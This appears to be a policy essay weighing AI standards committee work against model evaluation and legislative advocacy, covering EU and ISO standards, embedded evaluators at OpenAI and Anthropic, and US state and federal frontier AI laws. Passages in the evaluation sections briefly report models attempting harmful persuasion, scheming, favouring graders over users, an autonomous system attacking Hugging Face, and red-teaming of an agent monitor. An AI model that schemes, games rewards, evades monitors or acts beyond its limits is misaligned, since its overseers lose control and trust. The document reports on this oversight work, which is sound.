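A researcher on the committee can propose clauses that are less likely to become outdated. A clause that names a particular benchmark becomes useless once every new model gets nearly full marks on it. One that requires the provider to justify its choice of tests, and to repeat them after any significant change to the model, could stay useful much longer, but it is less demanding and leaves more to the auditor's judgement.

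In October 2026 the European Commission proposed reforms to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Four years is still a long time in AI. The proposal would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the standards bodies, which may help more. A faster organisation could then supply the test methods while the committee wrote the general rule.

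### Which companies a standard covers

The European standards have legal weight, but they mostly don't cover the companies that matter for frontier risk. JTC 21 is writing them for providers of high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The risk management standard should give a presumption of conformity with Article 9 of the AI Act, which sets the risk management duties for those systems, according to *Bruno Banelli*, StandICT.eu's profile of another expert working on the draft.

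A frontier developer would come under these rules if it sold its own hiring tool. A smaller company that builds such a tool on a frontier model would have to manage the tool's risks, and might press the model's developer for information. But the assessment starts from the system's intended purpose. Someone assessing a hiring tool will ask whether it rejects good candidates, and has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could help design a pathogen. A model that its developer uses only internally may never be assessed.

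Standards for general-purpose models would close much of this gap, but nobody has started on them. The Commission first wants to see how the Code of Practice works, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. A standard therefore cannot be finished by August 2027. If the Commission made a request in January 2027 and the work took 41 months, as EN 18286 did, the citation would come in June 2030. Even ISO's shortest schedule, 18 months, would run to July 2028.

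International standards cover more AI companies and products, but they have less legal force. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to any company that works with AI, and TS 42119-8 deals with the kind of product that frontier developers sell, but neither gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The preliminary project that Gealy leads at SC 42 might come closest to a frontier safety standard, because it covers AI models themselves. It is also the least certain of the three, because a preliminary project comes before the vote on whether to write a standard.

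### What ISO/IEC 42001 makes companies do

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best available evidence on the last link because frontier developers have adopted it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM all hold certificates, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. A certified company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Since 2025, a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the private bodies that audit and certify these companies.

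The certificate confirms that a company has a process for managing AI risks. As CEPA points out, it does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Some certificates, including Google's and Microsoft's, cover only parts of the company's AI operations. A developer could assess a dangerous ability, document its decision to release the model anyway and name the executive responsible, and the auditor might find nothing wrong with the process.

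It is hard to say how much of this behaviour is new. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have their own safety frameworks, which already name the people or groups who decide on severe risks. An outside audit of the process may well have added some discipline, but CEPA's account gives no sign that it changed a decision about a model.

The certificates do show that a company may adopt a standard even if it took little part in writing standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the committees, but the company still sought certification, presumably because its customers value it. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that standards "gave us structure" for managing risk. Synthesia is not a frontier developer, and a company in its position may learn more from a management standard than OpenAI does.

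Cihon, whose 2019 report urged researchers to join standards committees, has since said that a key limitation is that it is difficult to influence the leading companies through standards. Usually the leaders develop a good practice and a standard then spreads it to everyone else, which raises the minimum. Cihon did not think the difficulty was insurmountable, but using a standard to change what the leaders do would be unusual. Cihon suggested, among other things, a separate standards body for AI safety, drawn from organisations already concerned about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

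How much a higher minimum standard helps depends on where the danger comes from. If only the two or three most advanced developers could cause a catastrophe, it would do little. But companies that are behind today will later build models as capable as today's best, perhaps with smaller safety teams, and a standard could pass on what the leaders have learned by then. That is a reasonable case for standards work, but it is different from the hope of making the most advanced developers more careful now.

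### Roberts and Ziosi's study

Roberts and Ziosi reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They chose 50 interviewees whom they expected to disagree with one another: people who write standards in the traditional bodies, people who write competing documents in industry groups, and people in government and business who have to use the results. They included the last two groups because standards writers have an interest in seeing more standards. They used fairness in large language models as their case because it is complex but relatively mature as a policy subject, and they warned that one case could not represent the whole field.

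The interviewees thought well of the standards bodies' reputation and procedures but described four problems, including that companies have little incentive to adopt AI standards. Companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001, but not most of the others. Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and government AI safety institutes, publish guidance that serves a similar purpose, and people felt overwhelmed by the choice. A model's certificate might also lose its value soon after it is issued, because the model keeps changing.

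Values also caused trouble, because standards committees settle disagreements on technical grounds and fairness is only partly technical. Under the American four-fifths rule, a protected group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate. One interviewee said that a standard following that rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain. An existing ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy, which avoids the issue.

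The third problem was participation. SC 42 has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but civil society groups, small firms and people from poorer countries lacked the time and money to take part properly. Delegations from poorer countries often abstained. Some AI companies stayed away because a language model works without any AI standard, which gives its developer little reason to learn the committees' procedures.

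Finally, the technology is complicated and changes quickly. Researchers have well-tested ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts job applicants into two groups, but they agree much less on what fairness means for a system that writes free text on any subject. A committee that works by consensus cannot easily standardise something experts disagree about.

Roberts and Ziosi considered three responses. New organisations could replace the traditional bodies, as happened with internet standards, but companies wanted internet standards for their own purposes and have weaker reasons to write strict safety rules for themselves. The traditional bodies could speed up, but they would risk losing the careful consensus that gives their standards authority and would still be slower than their rivals. They preferred the third response, in which standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" matters, meaning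 well-established problems and general management procedures, and leave "leading-edge" ones, such as new methods for testing models, to faster institutions that can fill in the technical detail.

The advice that ISO should keep away from the frontier is more persuasive because ISO funded the research. Some of the proposed division already exists. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, is helping to write ISO/IEC 42003, a guide to applying ISO/IEC 42001, and wants the guide to show how companies can use benchmarks throughout a system's life. Roberts and Ziosi found that the links between standards bodies and government AI safety institutes were much weaker.

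### From fairness to catastrophic risk

Values are probably less of a problem when a standard deals with catastrophic risks. Countries have different equality laws, but none wants an AI system to help someone start a pandemic. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw criticise the European standard-setting process, but they accept that it works well for minimum levels of health and safety protection and find it worst at protecting fundamental rights, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

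Some of the disagreement would remain, however, because people who all want to avoid a catastrophe may still disagree about how large a chance of one to accept in return for a new model's benefits. Yeung and Shaw want the Commission to preside over the writing of rules where the public's interests conflict directly with the provider's, and frontier safety could easily be such a case.

Speed is a worse problem for catastrophic risk than for fairness. Roberts and Ziosi studied fairness, a relatively mature subject, and still found too little agreement for a detailed standard. Methods for detecting whether a model would deceive its testers, or could help an expert build a weapon, are newer. Some of their details would also be dangerous to publish in a standard that anyone can buy.

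Commercial incentives are probably also weaker for catastrophic risk. An employer that buys a biased hiring tool may face a discrimination claim, so it has a reason to ask the seller for evidence that the tool is fair. The victims of a catastrophe would mostly be strangers to both buyer and seller. Without a legal duty to comply, a strict standard on catastrophic risk would depend heavily on developers' goodwill.

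The value of participation is harder to judge. Fairness standards are worse when the people harmed by bias don't help write them. A standard on frontier risk needs people who have worked with the most capable models, but many of them work for companies with little interest in standards committees. An independent safety researcher could be unusually valuable there if she knows enough about those models to supply the expertise the companies would have brought.

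### The committee members' reply

People who do this work think the leading AI companies can learn from standards. Gealy and Koen Holtman, who led the AI Standards Lab's pilot, co-wrote with Ziosi and 20 others a comparison of five large developers' safety frameworks with risk management standards, including one for medical devices. The frameworks often fail to define risk, to explain why thresholds are set where they are, or to say how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards have established ways of doing all three, but they are often abstract and rarely provide for the kind of outside testing some frameworks include.

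This is a good answer to Cihon's limit, because a company can lead in building AI and still be behind aviation or medicine in managing risk. Standards normally spread existing good practice, so bringing it from those industries to AI is trailing-edge work in Roberts and Ziosi's sense. Several of the authors have a professional stake in standards, but anyone can check the comparison against published frameworks. The comparison shows what the developers could add, but whether a standard would make them add it depends on the incentives that the interviewees found so weak.

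Holtman has also responded to the objection that nobody knows how to verify the safety of a very powerful system, arguing that a committee does not need to know how. If its experts can't agree on any method for showing that a type of system is safe enough, the standard will give that system no way to comply. A company legally required to follow the standard could then never sell the system in the EU. Extremely unpredictable technologies would be the easiest cases, because the experts would soon agree that no test was good enough. Holtman added that the AI Act gives companies some other ways to comply, but he did not think these would let them avoid expert scrutiny.

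The argument for standards work is strongest when a standard sets how safe a system has to be. The draft of prEN 18228 leaves that to the provider, so a company may be able to comply by defending its own criteria even where outside experts disagree. Holtman and his co-authors say in their guide that companies are also free to ignore a harmonised standard and interpret the Act for themselves. They also describe how committees drop controversial material, which leaves a gap in the standard and lets the company carry on as before.

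Much therefore depends on how a clause handles missing evidence. Suppose a standard lists five approved tests, and the committee deletes the fifth because its members cannot agree on it. A provider then has to pass only four. If the standard instead requires the provider to show before release that each identified hazard is under control, the provider must still do so even when the committee cannot agree on a test. A safety specialist is more likely than most delegates to notice that difference while the group can still change the wording. At JTC 21 she could use that skill only on standards for high-risk systems, unless the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models.

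## Technical research and model evaluation as alternatives

A researcher worried about general-purpose models can look for ways to make them safer, or test those that companies have already built, without waiting for the Commission to request a standard. The part-time committee seat described earlier takes just under two fifths of a full-time working year. Some evaluation projects in 2026 took less time than that, and their researchers published within months.

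### From a paper to a changed model

A paper changes a model only if the model's developer acts on it. The developer's staff have to notice the result, reproduce it on their own systems, find a remedy that doesn't make the model worse for ordinary users, and build that remedy into training or monitoring. Then they have to keep it working in every later model. An outside researcher has little control over any of this after publishing.

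One recent example is *It's the Thought that Counts*, a June 2025 paper from the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI. The leading models already refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many complied when FAR.AI's researchers asked them to persuade somebody else to commit one. The researchers' test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, gives a model a statement to argue for and a reply from a doubtful user, and records whether the model tries to persuade the user. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to recruitment for terrorism. The test does not measure whether the persuasion succeeds, because it would be unethical to test on real people whether a model can recruit terrorists. In the first round, even the most cautious model tried to persuade the user in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

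Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion in fewer than 10 per cent of the clearly harmful cases, so the problem was evidently fixable. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied in almost all of them, up from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After FAR.AI disclosed the problem, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*.

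Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, was explaining a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, so it had a reason to present the work favourably. It didn't date the cut, but it was writing before August 2026, so the cut came at most about 14 months after the paper. By comparison, EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation.

The starting point for the cut is less clear. A fall of more than 50 percentage points can't have started at Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's near-total compliance is the likeliest starting point, but Kowal and colleagues found that the rate had swung widely from one Gemini release to the next. If the cut came before Gemini 3 Pro, it was reversed in that model. Either way, one successful intervention isn't enough, and somebody has to rerun the test on each new model.

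This was also a fairly easy problem, because companies know how to train a model to refuse. Scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend, is a much harder one. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming, describes its joint work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The two organisations tested training that OpenAI had designed to prevent scheming. They also showed that, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for. A company can learn from a result like that where to look, but not how to fix the problem. Many papers presumably have no effect on any company, and a success that a funder chose to publicise is weak evidence about the average.

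### Would the companies have done it anyway?

A newer objection, from 2026, is that companies would have paid for much of this research themselves. Safety work protects a developer's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the developer will spend on safety until another dollar there is worth as much to it as another dollar spent on making its models more capable. Suppose it therefore funds 100 units of work on refusals. If an outside group supplies 10 units free, the developer can cut its own effort to 90, and the total is still 100. The outside group will have done slight harm if the developer spends the savings on capabilities, as it may.

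The second part of the objection is that research preventing embarrassing failures in today's models may only remove pressure that would have produced the same safety effort a little later. Visible failures worry companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety, which reduces the failures and eventually the worry. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the attack shook the AI field. If it also made companies more willing to pay for safety work, the same kind of work by outsiders became easier to replace. On this view the best things to fund have little commercial use, such as research on controlling much more capable systems, methods for verifying a treaty, and political advocacy.

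The persuasion results fit this account only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic got close to zero within months, as one would expect of companies that fear bad publicity, although FAR.AI's test may have prompted them. Google had similar reasons to act but released a model that did worse. It knew about the problem, since its own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro recorded a greater propensity to manipulate than in earlier models. If Founders Pledge is right about the order of events, Google acted after outsiders had published the failure. Publicity works by making it more harmful to a company to leave a problem alone. The objection is therefore much weaker against people who expose failures than against people who supply fixes, and exposing a failure adds to the warning signs instead of hiding them.

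Commercial incentives also lead some developers to do very little safety work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. This doesn't refute the objection, because the amount of safety work that makes commercial sense for a company can be small. But a company that would have spent nothing on a problem has no spending to cut when free help arrives, so outside work could add its full value there, though xAI and DeepSeek might not use it.

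The objection is most useful when applied to a particular project, by asking whether a leading developer's own staff would have done the work within a year or so. If they would have, an outside researcher brings it forward by at most that year. The same reasoning gives some support to committee work, because companies have so little interest in writing standards on severe risks that they probably would not have done it themselves.

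### When AI does more of the research

AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building AI, which changes the value of a year of human research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

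Suppose a safety study takes 1,000 hours, half spent writing code and half choosing the question, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the study takes 550 hours, and even instantaneous coding would only reduce that to 500. If a share *f* of the work stays at human speed, the whole study can go at most 1/*f* times as fast, which is twice as fast when the share is a half and four times as fast when it is a quarter. Thomas Kwa has modelled the gains to Anthropic's researchers, in a discussion partly about this kind of bottleneck, but notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions.

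While AI research still depends on human judgement, each hour of that judgement becomes more valuable because it directs more machine work. A researcher who is good at picking questions and spotting misleading results adds more in a year than she used to, while one who mainly writes code adds less. If AI later takes over the judgement as well, human research in 2027 will be worth more than the same research in 2029, which is a reason not to spend the next 18 months learning how standards committees work.

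Committee work is harder to automate. AI can draft a clause and summarise 400 comments, but it doesn't shorten a twelve-week public enquiry, and national delegations still expect to argue with a person. However, models keep changing while the committee deliberates. If AI progress were twice as fast as before, 41 months would bring almost seven years of progress at the earlier pace.

### Evaluators inside the companies

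Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and the danger can depend as much on how the company monitors the model as on the model itself. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would let evaluators work inside their companies.

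METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic is an example of what such access makes possible. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, or a little over half a person-year, about 40 per cent more than the part-time committee seat requires. METR published the study on 5 November.

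The estimate of a doubled pace is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Even so, outsiders could not have produced this evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The internal models ruled that out. AP (2026) reported the finding the same day, and NPR later described calls for new regulation in response.

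METR has also checked Anthropic's reasoning about risk. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. One problem was that a survey of model use had weaknesses in its sample size and framing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A risk management standard can require a company to write down its argument, but someone with METR's skills and access still has to check whether the argument is sound.

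Smaller exercises can lead to quick changes. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. They found several new vulnerabilities and published their work in October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, though METR has not verified this. If OpenAI is right, six person-weeks of work changed how it monitors its own agents.

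OpenAI went further on 16 November, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with it. Apollo Research is committing six people for four months, or two person-years. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December judging how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation.

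Goodfire, the fourth, studies the internal workings of models. Its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. If so, Goodfire's work is the part of the programme that OpenAI would have been most likely to pay for anyway.

A researcher who joins one of these teams may add more than a funder who supports it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so money is probably not its tightest constraint. Suitable people are harder to find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in assessing frontier models among the requirements for evaluators, as well as independence from the company, which rules out holding its shares. A standards committee on frontier models would want much the same people, so the researchers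 best suited to it would also give up the most valuable evaluation work to join.

### Access on the company's terms

Evaluators see what the company agrees to show them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the November programme offers less than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

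Evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. Transluce may not publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally, which Apollo considers a neglected source of risk, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In the principles it published in September, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

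These rights can remove a lot of evidence from a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is a sensible safety concern, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The omission is awkward because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

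The terms of outside evaluations vary, and some are getting better. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and the company can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Transluce and Apollo can also disclose how restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

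None of this allows an evaluator to stop a release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a serious warning would reach people who oversee the company, but they would decide how to respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions. Unlike an evaluator, a law or mandatory standard could require a company to resolve any severe finding before release, and could guarantee access that the company now grants voluntarily and may withdraw.

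### From a test to a standard

A committee can't standardise a test until researchers have made it reliable. Suppose a delegate proposes that a model shall attempt harmful persuasion in no more than 30 per cent of cases on FAR.AI's test. Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 did so in about 90 per cent of clearly harmful cases on its low reasoning setting and about 25 per cent on its high one. The model would therefore fail on the low setting and pass on the high one, and the proposed clause doesn't specify which to use. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings, so a committee could not correct for the effect with a general rule.

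More experienced evaluators have had similar trouble. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its established suite of software tasks and reported that the result depended heavily on how it chose to handle the data. METR could explain those choices to its readers, but an auditor checking compliance with a standard would need to know in advance which choice was correct.

Evaluators can find out which conditions matter by varying them in a controlled way, as Bisconti and Galisai recommend. This is ordinary research that doesn't require joining a committee. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the new access arrangements that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

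The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI, has built a schema, a common format for recording evaluation results so that people can compare them across models and companies. Founders Pledge, which gave the coalition $63,000, explains that two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores because neither recorded its testing conditions. According to Founders Pledge, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has adopted the schema. With the reasoning setting recorded, a reader could see why two Gemini scores differed.

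The schema came from outside the formal standards bodies and reached a government user without their votes or enquiries. But it succeeded on a modest problem. Evaluators have little reason to oppose a common format, whereas a limit on harmful persuasion would cost some companies money. A well-recorded score can also come from a poor test. Someone still has to show that the test predicts harm, and someone with authority has to decide what score is acceptable.

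Embedded evaluation may itself be the next subject for a standard. OpenAI defended its programme to NPR partly by saying that no standards for such work exist, and it hopes to help establish best practices. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a document on minimum operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to describe the terms of its pilot. If a formal committee takes up the subject, the companies will have clear views on redaction and staff approval. A delegate who has worked under such restrictions could tell the committee which ones hid something important, which is hard to learn without doing evaluations first.

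## Legislative advocacy as an alternative

A legislature can make it illegal for a company to release a dangerous model, whereas evaluators and standards committees cannot stop the release. Advocates try to get such laws passed by meeting lawmakers and their staff, holding briefings, suggesting wording for bills and endorsing the bills they like. They also encourage voters to contact their representatives, and some spend money on elections.

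American supporters of legislative advocacy usually prioritize Congress. They argue that all governance work ultimately aims to change what a few very rich companies do, and that standards bodies and testing groups need either the companies' cooperation or a law behind them. Congress can overrule the companies, and its laws usually last long enough to apply when more dangerous models arrive. Supporters also think policy researchers have already found several measures worth enacting, such as requiring a developer to consult an auditor, insurer or regulator before it deploys a billion-dollar model. They believe the remaining obstacle is that companies profit from releasing early, which more policy papers won't change.

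A lasting law is an advantage only if it is a good one. Congress has on average fully repealed fewer than one law per two-year term, so an advocate who helps pass a badly designed statute may be unable to get it repealed. Legislatures can also weaken a law before companies have to obey it, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small Washington group that lobbied Congress about catastrophic risks from AI. Its model bill would have required developers of the most powerful systems to get a licence, provided for evaluations by independent auditors and given the government emergency powers. The staff knew the bill was ambitious, so they also drafted narrower bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models.

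In two years, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held over 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers. In three cases, a congressional office accepted CAIP's edits to a draft bill. The edits included wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

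Each million dollars in CAIP's two-year budget works out to roughly $2,500 per meeting and $333,000 per accepted edit. The second figure is a little unfair, since many of the meetings were meant to introduce the subject to people who, the executive director estimated, had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. But an edit to a draft changes nothing until the bill becomes law, and as of the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed a law on frontier safety.

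A former employee admitted that nobody really knows whether CAIP's work had an impact. CAIP had been building relationships and preparing legislative text for a future crisis, when Congress might suddenly want both. Closing after two years is close to the worst outcome for that plan, because the work comes before any benefit. The former employee blamed the closure partly on funders' high bar for advocacy and partly on CAIP's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise, and lost two founding members after disagreements about its direction. Even so, CAIP credits itself with three specific changes to legislative texts, which is more than an outsider can identify for most members of a standards committee.

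The director estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. The former employee thought five to one was more realistic. Either ratio suggests that advocacy is neglected, but neither shows how much another advocate would add. If congressional staff have half an hour a year for AI, a second advocate might take the first one's slot. CAIP's staff thought it more likely that each meeting made the next one easier to get. They cited Representative Bill Foster, who came to their demonstration of AI risks and later attended other AI safety events, but he is only one example and may already have been interested.

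One objection readers raised online was that companies already want safe products and would adopt a good technical solution, so alignment research is more promising than trying to outlobby an industry that will raise hundreds of billions of dollars. The director agreed that companies would adopt most good technical ideas, and said the argument was only about governance research. The three-to-one ratio is therefore not a reason for alignment researchers to become lobbyists.

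Another reader thought advocates had already done harm by working so closely with the Biden administration that Republicans came to oppose AI safety measures. The director thought this opposition was shallow and blamed advocates for not insisting on sponsors from both parties. Later events support both views. Republicans have co-written the main federal bill on frontier safety, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

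A third dispute was about how strong the opposition is. The director had counted 299 corporate lobbyists. A reader with lobbying experience replied that most of them cover many subjects besides AI, and that in 2024 several people at one firm represented both OpenAI and a safety group. The director answered that the number mattered because, with that many people watching, the industry would notice any safety bill before it got far.

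### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

Advocates have achieved more in the states. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training a frontier model, be able to shut the model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a new state agency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

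Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Counting from January 2024, to include the failed bill, the effort took 21 months to produce a law and 24 to bring it into force. EN 18286 took 17 months longer than that, and it doesn't cover frontier models as such.

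In New York, the Secure AI Project worked with Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes on the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and the governor signed it that December. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The table draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The 2027 and 2028 dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

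| Law | Main duties of large frontier developers | Outside audit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Optional, with the same disclosure | January 2027 |
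| SB 315 (Illinois) | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks | Required every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

The later bills in California, New York and Illinois are all much weaker than SB 1047, and none requires developers to be able to shut a model down. Legislators added an audit requirement to California's SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement after fierce opposition. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while those that mirrored what the industry already did became law.

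The leading developers had published safety frameworks before anyone required them to, so these laws, like many standards, may add little to what those companies already do. But a developer can now face a penalty for breaking its published commitments, can't quietly stop publishing them, and must report serious incidents to the government. Companies with weaker safety practices have the same duties once they are large enough. The Illinois audit probably adds the most, since no frontier developer had to admit outside auditors before.

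Advocates can also try again after a defeat. In September 2026, two years after the SB 1047 veto, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. But any one bill is unlikely to pass. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposes most such laws, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine.

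### The fight over a federal law

Congress can undo what advocates have won in the states by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. The technology industry has repeatedly asked for this. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts the attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard".

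Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise in June, the draft Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety rules. In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate AI model development, and federal rules would have replaced the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety advocacy group, called preempting state laws a "generational mistake" and ran ads in Massachusetts pressing Trahan to oppose it.

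The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, thought this response gave up real safety gains. The draft would have applied a more enforceable version of the strongest state laws nationwide and given more money to CAISI, the government's testing body. In his view, safety groups rejected it because they expected a better offer later and wanted to keep an alliance with unions, child safety groups and populists who would never trade state powers for a narrow safety law. Leicht thought both bets were reasonable but worried that politicians with new ideas for a compromise would now expect an advertising campaign against them.

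The first bet has gone well so far. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that in July Obernolte and Trahan put the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it includes independent audits. As introduced, it would still have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan announced a rewrite that would let more protective state laws stand, making the federal rules a minimum.

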